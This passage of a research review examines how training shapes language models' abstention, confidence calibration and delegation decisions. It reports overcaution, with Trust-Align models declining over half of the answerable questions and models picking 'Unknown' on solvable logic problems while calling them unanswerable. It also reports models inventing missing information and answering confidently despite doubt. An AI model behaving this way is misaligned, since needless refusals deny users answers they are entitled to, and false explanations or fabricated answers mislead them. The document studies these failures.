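#### What accuracy training does to confidence

Accuracy training lowered the risk of selective answering in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 points on average. But it can also make a model's confidence signals less useful. In Llama, log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. This may be because RL makes repeated answers more alike, including wrong ones, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

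The damage matters most when an operator wants only a few, very reliable answers. At 14.7% coverage on Natural Questions, accuracy training raised Qwen2.5-7B's risk from 19.8% to 36.9% when semantic entropy was used to select answers. When a probe refitted after training was used instead, the risk fell from 28.2% to 23.8%.

The probe must be trained on labelled answers, but at run time it adds only a small classifier. Semantic entropy needs no labels, but the model must generate ten extra answers for every question.

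#### A threshold on top of abstention training

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a probe to the answers that TruthRL chose to give, using Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, this combination performed about as well as TAPS at every coverage it could reach. On the other two datasets, it sometimes had lower risk than TAPS at low coverage, but TAPS was better near TruthRL's own answer rate. Learning to abstain may therefore help in applications that need few answers and very low risk. But the combination can't raise coverage above TruthRL's own answer rate, because TruthRL produces no answer when it abstains.

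In mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues found that training with ternary rewards worked better than applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence when the penalty for wrong answers was high. They did not compare the two methods at equal answer rates, so the gain could have come from better answers or from better choices about which questions to answer.

### R-Tuning and UCPO at their own coverage

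R-Tuning answered between 15% and 74% of the questions, depending on the setting. When the starting model answered the same share of questions, using a semantic entropy threshold to choose them, its error rate on the questions it answered was lower in all nine settings, by 5.4 percentage points on average. On Natural Questions with Llama, for instance, 42.9% of R-Tuning's answers were wrong, compared with 32.1% of the starting model's.

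TruthRL with a reward of 0, by contrast, beat the same reference by 4.4 points, so answering fewer questions does not fully explain its advantage over R-Tuning.

Zhang and colleagues do not separate how much of R-Tuning's risk comes from its ability to answer and how much from its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. R-Tuning's training targets contain no reasoning, whereas the starting model reasons before it answers, so worse answers could explain much of R-Tuning's deficit. The probe is also trained with supervision, so supervised learning can produce good choices about what to withhold without changing the answering model.

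The results for UCPO show that RL does not guarantee an improvement either. UCPO (Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization) dynamically calculates the advantage of abstaining instead of giving abstentions a fixed reward, which is meant to prevent collapse. Its average risk was 7.3 points higher than that of the starting model with semantic entropy. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B trained with UCPO answered 41% of the questions, about twice TruthRL's share, and 72% of those answers were wrong.

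### How far the abstention reward moves the answer rate

The obvious way to control TruthRL's answer rate (coverage) is to change the reward for abstaining. Increasing it from −0.5 to 0 and then to +0.5 raises the ideal threshold for answering, so coverage should fall. The table shows coverage in per cent for the three rewards in that order.

| Model | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
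| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7 / 50.6 / 47.0 | 19.5 / 19.7 / 23.2 | 73.9 / 72.7 / 72.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.1 / 50.5 / 46.4 | 20.3 / 20.1 / 19.0 | 79.1 / 78.1 / 76.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 / 77.5 / 75.5 | 38.2 / 43.4 / 45.5 | 91.7 / 90.1 / 92.4 |

In eight of the nine settings, coverage varied by less than five points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, it varied by 7.3 points in the wrong direction, with the model answering more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher.

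Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with lower rewards for abstaining. At −1, where an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, the model answered almost everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, although the model should ideally abstain only when its chance of being correct is below 5%. Raising the reward to −0.75, −0.5 and 0 changed coverage little.

The jump may occur because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of five outputs with three wrong answers and two abstentions, every advantage is zero if wrong answers and abstentions both score −1. If abstentions score −0.9 instead, each has an advantage of +1.22, the same as it would with a reward of 0. So when every sampled answer to a question is wrong, a slightly higher reward for abstaining has the same effect as a much higher one.

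This can't be the whole explanation, because the range was wider in other trials. In the trial by Wei and colleagues, the same three rewards moved Llama's answer rate by 18 points when the model had retrieved web pages. Mohamadi and colleagues, whose algorithm omits the division, found an even wider range. The narrow range is well documented for questions answered from memory, but abstention rewards don't always produce it.

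An external threshold gives reliable control over how many questions a model answers. Guaranteeing a certain chance that an answer is correct is harder, because the score must be a calibrated probability. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. With a threshold of 75%, this did worse than instructing the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain". Zhang and colleagues fitted and tested each probe on the same dataset, so their results don't show whether calibration transfers to a new one.

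### Judging before and after answering

In Yang and colleagues' study, a probe made clearly worse decisions than RL, which appears to be the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Their comparison of RL with supervised fine-tuning also suggests that RL can improve a model's choice of which questions to solve. Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on a teacher's reasons, chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right. Out of every 100 questions, it took on about 11 that it couldn't solve and delegated about 10 that it could. The RL model chose to solve a similar share, 85%, and 87.8% of its decisions were right.

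However, the probe in Yang and colleagues' study used only the question, while the one in TAPS used the model's state after a finished answer. Yang and colleagues also tested scores that use finished answers, without training the model to produce them. The table shows Macro F1. The first two rows give the best score of each kind in each column, which slightly overstates how well each kind performs.

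| Basis of the decision | Qwen3-4B, math | Qwen3-4B, science | OLMo2-7B, math | OLMo2-7B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| One finished answer | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RL decision before answering | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Using an answer improved results in every column, and using five improved them more. RL outperformed every score based on the question alone. It also outperformed agreement among five answers in mathematics, but scored lower than agreement in science, by 0.11 and 0.07.

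The labelling rules may explain part of this split. The majority-correct rule for science selects questions on which most answers agree. Under the any-correct rule for mathematics, a question can count as solvable even when its answers disagree, so agreement is a less reliable sign of solvability there.

Moon's results support the same conclusion, though less firmly. He compared the abstentions of 12 open model checkpoints with abstentions based on P(True) and on P(IK), an estimate made before answering of whether the model knows the answer. At the same coverage, the models withheld about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than P(True) would have, and about 6 fewer than P(IK), though the second difference could be due to chance. Moon calls these comparisons fragile because they changed with the grading method, the checkpoint and the treatment of answers that differed between prompts.

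The two main studies therefore conflict only in part. Zhang and colleagues show that a good score applied to a finished factual answer can match what TruthRL learned about abstaining. Yang and colleagues show that RL makes better decisions than a probe of the question when the decision comes before any answer. However, the RL model writes out an assessment first, using about 150 tokens per question for Qwen3-4B in mathematics, and the probe does not. The Macro F1 scores of the RL model and the probe also come from different delegation rates. The studies still disagree about mathematics, where RL's early decisions beat even scores based on five answers. Neither study tested a trained probe of finished answers in mathematics.

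One experiment could settle this. Researchers would freeze a solver, train a separate copy of it with RL to decide whether the solver should attempt each question, and fit three probes, one on the question, one on an untrained copy's written assessment of the question, and one on the solver's finished answer. The RL model and the probes would use the same factual and mathematical questions and the same labels, based on the solver's single-attempt success rate. The relative probability of the RL model's words for "solve" and "delegate" would serve as its score, and varying the threshold on that score would let researchers compare it with the probes at every coverage.

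With the solver frozen, differences in risk could not come from better answers. If the RL model had lower risk than all three probes, RL would have taught it something about its limits that the probes can't extract. If the probe of the written assessment matched the RL model, the benefit would come from reasoning before deciding. If only the probe of finished answers matched it, RL would still be worthwhile where producing an answer first is too slow or expensive.

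## Tests of released models

Most released language models have had no training aimed at abstention, so how often they abstain is a by-product of their other training. Developers usually fine-tune a base model to follow instructions, then train it on preferences between pairs of responses. Many finish with RL that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check.

### Post-training stage by stage

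*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix ordinary questions with more than 35,000 that call for abstention. Some of these have no known answer, rest on a false assumption, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out a necessary detail or don't make clear what the user wants. For three datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A problem about a baker's sales might then read only "How much money did the baker make?"

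Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measure *recall*, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. A model that refused everything would have perfect recall, but they report that needless abstentions were generally rare. Most of the questions are impossible for any model to answer, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can detect defective questions and is weaker evidence about whether it can recognize its own limits.

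To see what each stage of training does, the researchers used Tülu 3, a series of models built on Llama 3.1. Tülu 3's developers released checkpoints after SFT, then after DPO, and finally after PPO with rewards for correct mathematics and for following instructions that a program can verify.

Recall rose on most kinds of question during SFT and DPO, but it fell sharply during SFT on questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such questions. If nearly every problem in the data comes with a solution, SFT teaches the model to give one even when the problem is incomplete.

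The RL stage then lowered recall. The 70-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern to the 8-billion-parameter one. But each stage used different data as well as a different method, and RL started from a model that SFT and DPO had already changed. The checkpoints therefore show the effect of one recipe, but they don't separate the effect of RL from that of its training problems.

### Reasoning models

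Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. DeepSeek R1 Distill started from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 started from Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, where they are most accurate.

The developers of both models used SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model, so this drop is not a direct effect of RL. The stronger model may have acquired its habits through RL and passed them on, but the comparison can't show this.

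The reasoning models often invented the missing information. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. When s1.1 had more tokens for reasoning, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and less often on another.

A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing needless abstentions. A prompt adds no knowledge about the particular question, so some of the failure comes from what the models tend to output. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that prompting would fix the models' underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

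### Confidence after SFT and after RL for correct answers

A model that never abstains can still be used for selective answering if its confidence helps predict whether its answers are correct. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data from seven benchmark tasks. For multiple-choice and classification questions, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, the model answered and then judged whether its answer was correct, and they measured confidence as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

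| Model | Accuracy, % | Calibration error | Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT gave by far the best confidence scores. GRPO slightly reduced the starting model's calibration error and hardly changed its ranking of answers, although Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO made confidence less reliable. The developer had already trained the starting model with GRPO, so the experiment mainly shows that more GRPO did not fix its overconfidence.

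The trivia results show more precisely what GRPO did. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups. The table gives the accuracy and average confidence of the five middle groups, in order of increasing confidence.

| Group | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% / 0.23 | 15% / 0.23 | 17% / 0.00 |
| 4 | 34% / 0.98 | 23% / 0.31 | 30% / 0.00 |
| 5 | 45% / 1.00 | 44% / 0.46 | 44% / 0.01 |
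| 6 | 59% / 1.00 | 64% / 0.64 | 67% / 0.96 |
| 7 | 74% / 1.00 | 81% / 0.78 | 79% / 1.00 |

After SFT, confidence follows accuracy closely. After GRPO, it jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 between the groups with 44% and 67% accuracy. The two objectives should produce these results. The training data included questions about whether an answer was correct, and GRPO gave a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so the ideal point to switch from "No" to "Yes" is 50% accuracy. Before training, the model switched at roughly 30%. GRPO therefore improved the yes-or-no decision on trivia but left the probabilities almost useless for any other threshold.

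Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Adjusting this threshold would give an operator more control over lookups by the SFT model than by the starting model. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased lookups from 25.0% to 30.6% of questions for the starting model and from 1.6% to 83.5% for the SFT model.

The SFT result depended on suitable targets. For mathematics and trivia, Xie and colleagues used correct answers that the model itself had written. On one mathematics dataset, training on these answers raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, but training on the solutions supplied with the dataset lowered it to 83.1%. The loss resembles the forgetting that other researchers found with off-policy targets.

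#### When the final word only repeats the reasoning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues) found a similar difference in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on commonsense questions or content moderation and also tested it on a related dataset absent from training. On average across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, SFT raised accuracy from 80.1% to 83.2% and cut calibration error from 18.2 to 6.3 percentage points. GRPO raised accuracy more, to 86.0%, but its calibration error was 13.3 points.

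Calibration error was lower after GRPO than in the starting model in all twelve cases, but mostly because accuracy had improved. A model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its error rate, which would be 14.0 points for the GRPO models, and their actual calibration error was barely lower.

Yaldiz and colleagues traced the problem to how the models reach a decision. They sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, and in at least 94.6% of these the model gave its final choice a probability above 0.99. When they replaced the reasoning for one question with reasoning from another that had led to a different choice, the model switched to that choice in 92–100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability is a poor indicator of whether that conclusion is right.

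This also makes the comparison with SFT less direct. The SFT models chose a label without reasoning, so their probabilities still reflected uncertainty about the question, whereas the GRPO models reasoned before choosing. A fairer test would measure the GRPO models' confidence by sampling several lines of reasoning and counting how many reach each choice.

### The effect of the reward

The successful trials of RL for abstention used different rewards, so these findings do not conflict with them. Both calibration studies gave 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else. This scheme does not reward a model for saying "I don't know" or for assigning a realistic probability to its answer. In the trial by Wei and colleagues, a reward of this kind almost eliminated abstention, while the ternary reward preserved it.

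Confidence became much better calibrated when Damani and colleagues added a Brier score to the correctness reward. Yaldiz and colleagues kept the correctness reward but added a small supervised loss on the final choice instead of a Brier score. The target gave the choice a probability of 1 if it was right and spread the probability evenly over all the options if it was wrong. Average accuracy stayed at 86.3%, and calibration error fell from 13.3 to 8.5 points.

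### "Unknown" as an answer to solvable questions

Instruction tuning can also make models abstain when they should answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems in which a conclusion is either true or false given some statements. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, which was never the correct answer, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Adding the option to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect.

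The models chose the third option almost as often even when it was "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and in one response a model described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

When Ling and colleagues removed the third option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% right. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the models could have answered, but guessing between two options would give 50%. If the models either knew the answer or guessed, they knew only about a third of the answers. Abstaining also reduced wrong answers from about 21% of all questions to 6%. At a 66% success rate, answering is better than abstaining under TruthRL's usual reward, but abstaining would be better if it earned +0.5.

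When the models were asked why they had abstained, their explanation in 94.6–100% of cases was that the question was unanswerable, not that it was beyond their own abilities. A system that relied on this explanation would not delegate the question to a stronger model, even though a stronger model could solve it.

To find where needless abstention comes from, Ling and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 at four sizes. In the two smallest, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and needless abstention. In the two largest, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, the difference in abstention largely disappeared. They also tracked the predicted next word through the layers of OLMo 3 7B. Offering "Unknown" as an option raised its probability most in the version trained with SFT and least in one trained with RL directly from the base model.

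Ling and colleagues suggest that instruction data use the same response for unanswerable questions and difficult ones, so the model learns how to word an abstention but not when each reason for abstaining applies. This explanation is consistent with the sharp drop for Tülu 3. SFT can make a model readily choose "Unknown" when the prompt offers it, but also readily try to solve a problem that lacks essential information.

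### Recent models on facts they could not have learned

Xie and colleagues cite Barkan, Black and Sourbut's *Do large language models know what they are capable of?* (2025) as evidence that self-evaluation remains poorly developed and often badly calibrated. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) measured abstention in 27 models, using 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft and a March 2025 copy of its wiki. The copy covers 700 of the questions, and the other 300 concern features that the wiki documented only later.

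One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The game's developers added this item in 2025, and the correct answer is 4 points. Llama 3.3 70B, without any documents, answered 8. Qwen3 32B, given pages about other kinds of horse armour, answered that copper armour was not a recognised item and would give 0. Thakur and colleagues call the second answer a *premise denial* and do not count it as correct abstention, because a model's training data can't show whether the item was added later.

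The table shows results, in percentages, for some of the newer models. "Documents" means five passages retrieved from the wiki, and the last two columns also apply to that condition.

| Model | Correct abstention, no documents | Correct abstention, documents | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0 | 70.3 | 97.6 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 71.3 | 95.1 | 76.2 |
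| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 6.0 | 83.3 | 95.7 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, no reasoning | 2.3 | 36.0 | 99.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning | 0.5 | 15.6 | 99.9 | 76.3 |

Across all models and settings, providing documents raised correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. It also raised the share of answerable questions attempted, so the models were not just more cautious. But when models could request up to two more searches if they judged the passages insufficient, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy rose by less than one point. In one example, GPT-OSS 120B abstained correctly with the first five passages but, when allowed further searches, used a page on the Magma Cube to answer a question about the newer Sulfur Cube. It is unclear from this comparison which part of the process caused the overall fall in correct abstention.

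Correct abstention had no significant association with a model's size or release date. Thirteen models could run with or without a reasoning stage, which allowed a comparison on identical weights. Without documents, reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of the thirteen and raised it in none, with an average fall of 14 points. More than half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the finding changes if these denials count as abstentions. With documents, reasoning made no consistent difference.

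The comparison on identical weights isolates the effect of reasoning when answering. Differences between model families are harder to interpret. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 differ in training data, size and design as well as in any use of SFT and RL, so the gap between them can't be attributed to a training method. The closed models tested are the cheaper versions from OpenAI and Google, and the companies' larger models may behave differently.

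### Models trained to abstain, tested by others

Thakur and colleagues gave the same questions, with documents, to three models whose developers had trained them to abstain. Two of them, the Trust-Align models, were trained by preference optimization to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise abstain. The third, Abstain-R1, was trained with SFT and then GRPO, without retrieved documents. All three started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. In the table's accuracy column, an abstention on an answerable question counts as an error.

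| Model | Correct abstention, % | Answerable questions attempted, % | Accuracy on answerable questions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7 | about 98 | 49.1 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7 | 73.1 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | about 96 | 57.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7 | 42.7 | 24.5 |

The Trust-Align models made more correct abstentions, but in doing so they declined more than half of the questions they should have answered. Their training to abstain when the documents lack the answer explains little of these wrong refusals, because retrieval found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions.

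The Trust-Align models were also not very good at choosing which questions to decline. On the answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, the original 3-billion-parameter model scored 43.2%, only slightly below its overall 49.1%. On the questions that Trust-Align 3B attempted, the original model's accuracy works out at about 57%, compared with 52.2% for Trust-Align. For the larger pair, the same calculation gives 65% for the original model and 57.4% for Trust-Align. Training therefore seems to have made the models answer somewhat less accurately, as well as less often.

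Abstain-R1 kept far more of its answers, but much of its abstention comes from its prompt. With the same prompt template, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B abstained correctly on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts on answerable questions by 2.8 points.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that training moved all three models along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering, without improving on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning matched Abstain-R1's rate of correct abstention while attempting 78.7% of answerable questions. Abstain-R1 has only 3 billion parameters, so this is a demanding comparison, and its gain over the same model without that training, given the same prompt, suggests that the training taught it something useful. These results don't isolate the effect of RL,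 because Abstain-R1 also had a supervised stage and the Trust-Align models learned a different task from different data.

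## Transfer to new subjects and tasks

Developers can't collect capability labels for every kind of question users will ask, so a trained model has to judge its ability on subjects and tasks not covered in training. Suppose a developer trains a model to solve or delegate mathematics problems, then gives it programming problems. The model attempted all the programming problems before this training, but now it delegates some and has a higher Macro F1.

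Training may simply make the model delegate more often, on easy questions as well as hard ones. The model may instead learn to recognise questions from a hard dataset, such as a mathematics competition, which does not help with questions from an unfamiliar source. It may learn to estimate which problems are difficult for language models in general, but these estimates will be wrong where this particular model is unusually strong or weak. Or it may learn to predict which questions it will get wrong itself.

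### A habit of delegating more

Before training, the Qwen3 models marked nearly every question "solve", so even random delegation would raise their Macro F1. If a model can solve a share *s* of the questions and marks the same share "solve" at random, its precision and recall are both about *s* for "solve" and about 1 − *s* for "delegate". Its Macro F1 is then about

½[*s* + (1 − *s*)] = 0.5,

whatever the mix of questions. On science questions, Yang and colleagues measured 0.42 for Qwen3-4B before training and 0.50 for random decisions, so a rise of 0.08 requires no judgement at all.

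They tested each trained *policy*, meaning a trained model's way of deciding, on the subject it had not seen. The table shows Macro F1.

| Trained on, tested on | Model | SFT, label only | SFT, own reason | SFT, teacher's reason | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, math | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Science, math | Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Math, science | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
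| Math, science | Qwen3-4B | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

When trained on science and tested on mathematics, both models scored highest with RL. Their scores were almost as high as the 0.80 achieved by RL models trained on mathematics. For Qwen3-4B, RL's lead over SFT was only 0.03, less than the variation between repeated runs of some SFT methods.

When models trained on mathematics were tested on science, RL clearly outperformed SFT for Qwen3-1.7B. For Qwen3-4B, RL scored slightly below two of the SFT versions, but all three were barely better than random decisions, so no method taught this model to make useful decisions about science questions.

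These results are harder to interpret because the mathematics labels were any-correct and the science labels were majority-correct. A policy that transferred perfectly from mathematics would still attempt science questions that the model answers correctly only 20% of the time, and those decisions would usually be errors under the science labels. The science policies also had more training.

SFT on a teacher's reasons produced better decisions about mathematics after training on science questions (0.73 and 0.75) than after training on mathematics questions (0.69 and 0.64). A high score on this mathematics test is therefore weak evidence that a method transfers well.

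Yang and colleagues tested a larger change of task, programming, with 722 Python problems from three benchmarks (HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench), and ran each generated program against unit tests. They compared the untrained models with the RL policies but did not test SFT, so the results can't show whether RL or SFT transfers better to code. The table's scores for random delegation are calculated from each policy's delegation rate and the share of problems the model could solve.

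| Model and training subject | Delegated, % | Macro F1 before training | Random delegation at the same rate | Macro F1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, math | 17 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 13 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B, math | 8 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 11 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

More frequent delegation accounts for between a quarter and just over a third of each rise, and the rest comes from which problems the model delegates. Yang and colleagues checked this by shuffling each policy's decisions among problems from the same source, which keeps the number of delegations the same but randomizes which problems are delegated. The actual scores were 7.8 to 10.6 standard deviations above the average after shuffling.

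The transferred policies were still overconfident. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B delegated 124 problems and would have solved only 15% of them, so most of these delegations were justified. But it attempted the other 598 and failed about 200, which means it delegated only about 35% of the problems it couldn't solve. Qwen3-4B, also trained on mathematics, attempted 80% of medium-difficulty problems but could solve only 32%.

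### Recognising a hard dataset

The mathematics test mixes 300 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 100 competition problems from MATH500, and 90 problems from AIME, a much harder American examination. A policy could do well on this mixture without judging any question individually.

Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, of which the model can solve 95, and 100 hard ones, of which it can solve 20. A policy that attempts every easy question and delegates every hard one has an F1 of 0.88 for "solve" and 0.86 for "delegate". Its Macro F1 is 0.87, although it only separates the easy questions from the hard ones.

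Yang and colleagues measured this effect in their six RL models trained on mathematics. They shuffled the "solve" and "delegate" decisions within each source 100,000 times, which kept the number of each fixed, and recalculated Macro F1 across all three sources after each shuffle. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Actual Macro F1 | Average after shuffling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
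| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.4 | 73.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.1 | 70.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.2 | 68.1 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 67.7 | 7.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 88.6 | 83.3 | 5.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 88.6 | 85.1 | 3.4 |

All six differences are too large to attribute to chance, so the policies distinguish between questions from the same source. But much of each score remains after shuffling. Random decisions would score about 50, so Qwen3-4B scores about 30 points above random. A policy based only on how often to delegate questions from each source would get about 20 of those points. For OLMo2-13B, such a policy would get 35 of its 39 points above random.

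These proportions are upper limits on what the policies gained by recognising sources. A policy that judged each question individually would also delegate more AIME questions than GSM8K questions, and the shuffled scores would include that benefit. The test also pools the three sources, so a policy may distinguish well between questions from one source and poorly between those from another.

Policies trained on science probably scored so well on mathematics because the mathematics questions vary widely in difficulty. Even a rough sense of difficulty separates GSM8K from AIME, while the science questions all come from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and offer fewer such clues. But reliance on sources doesn't easily explain Qwen3-4B's failure to transfer from mathematics to science, because that model had the largest difference in the shuffling test and still transferred worse than Qwen3-1.7B. The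 shuffling test covered only RL models, so it can't show whether RL's lead over SFT in mathematics comes from telling sources apart or from judging individual questions.

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, after RL on the original mathematics questions, on Omni-MATH, a separate mathematics benchmark that rates the difficulty of each problem. The model chose to solve 90.7% of problems in the easiest band and 5.8% in the hardest, and the rate fell almost linearly with difficulty (*R*² = 0.938). If the model had simply learned to delegate at a fixed rate, it would have chosen to solve the same share of problems in every band.

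The straight line describes average rates, so it can fit well even when many individual decisions are wrong. Macro F1 on Omni-MATH was 0.67, well above random but below the 0.80 scored on the original sources.

### General difficulty or the model's own limits

A policy that delegates harder problems may be responding only to how hard they are for most models. To test whether it also reflects the model's own limits, Yang and colleagues compared the Qwen3 models with OLMoE-1B-7B, which another laboratory trained on different data. They measured each model's success rate on each of the 722 programming problems as the share of 32 sampled solutions that passed the tests.

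The two models' success rates are correlated, at 0.67 for Qwen3-1.7B and OLMoE and 0.53 for Qwen3-4B and OLMoE. A policy that followed one would therefore appear to follow the other as well. A *partial correlation* removes this overlap. If *d* is the decision to solve, *a* the model's own success rate and *b* OLMoE's, the correlation between *d* and *a* with *b* held constant is

(*r*(*d*,*a*) − *r*(*d*,*b*) *r*(*a*,*b*)) / √[(1 − *r*(*d*,*b*)²)(1 − *r*(*a*,*b*)²)].

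Across the four policies, the partial correlation with the model's own success rate, controlling for OLMoE's, was 0.22 to 0.32. The partial correlation with OLMoE's success rate, controlling for the model's own, was 0.04 to 0.09. The difference was statistically significant for every policy.

Yang and colleagues also compared the RL policy with a rule that delegates the same number of problems, choosing those that OLMoE solved least often. The policy's Macro F1 was 0.05 to 0.06 higher in all four cases, although the policy used only the text of each problem and the rule used the results of 32 programs. For Qwen3-1.7B trained on mathematics, the policy scored 0.64 and the rule scored 0.58.

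Random delegation at the same rate would have scored 0.46 there, so using another model's results was enough to achieve about two-thirds of the improvement over random. In the other three cases, the proportion is between 57% and 67%. Much of the benefit on coding could therefore come from recognizing which problems are generally difficult, and a smaller part from knowing the model's own limits.

A single comparison model is also a limited measure of general difficulty. Each model's success may depend partly on difficulty common to all models and partly on its own strengths and weaknesses. If the second part matters more for OLMoE than for Qwen3, a policy that tracked only the common difficulty would match Qwen3's results better than OLMoE's, even with no knowledge specific to Qwen3. Yang and colleagues rule out a simpler objection, that OLMoE's success rates were measured less reliably, by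 showing that their estimates for both models are almost equally reliable. Repeating the comparison with the average success rate of many models in place of OLMoE's would be a stronger test.

### Swapping policies between model sizes

If a policy reflects its own model's limits, it should fit that model better than it fits a larger or smaller one. Yang and colleagues tested three RL policies, trained for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with each of the three models as the solver. For each pair, the table gives the share of questions the policy chose to solve minus the solver's accuracy, in percentage points. A positive value means the policy attempts more questions than the solver gets right.

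| Policy trained for | 1.7B solver | 4B solver | 8B solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.3 | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +11.0 | +7.3 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +11.0 | +7.4 | +7.2 |

The average size of the gap was 4.9 points for matched pairs and 7.2 for mismatched ones. This difference is weak evidence that the models know their own limits, because it comes from how badly the two larger models' policies fit the smallest solver. The 1.7B policy was closer to each solver's accuracy than the 4B and 8B policies were. Using it for all three solvers would give an average gap of 2.4 points, about half the average for matched pairs.

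The test had little chance of detecting a difference between the larger models because their accuracies are nearly the same (81.8% and 82.0%). A gap in overall rates also can't show whether a policy chose the right questions. Yang and colleagues call this comparison only suggestive. Scoring each policy's decisions against each solver's labels at equal delegation rates would test the claim directly.

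### Abstention training on unseen questions

Researchers who trained models to say "I don't know" have made conflicting claims about transfer. Zhang, Diao and colleagues describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that a model can learn on some tasks and use on others. In one test of their method, R-Tuning, they trained models on half of the subjects in ParaRel or MMLU and tested them on the other half. They measured average precision, which is high when a model's confident answers are correct. R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons and lower in two. On ParaRel, the difference ranged from a gain of 13.2 points with LLaMA-13B to a loss of 3.5 with LLaMA-7B.

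The R-Tuning paper also tested models on HaluEval-QA after training them on a mixture of five other datasets. R-Tuning again had higher average precision than ordinary fine-tuning. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so neither test measures the transfer of self-assessment separately from accuracy.

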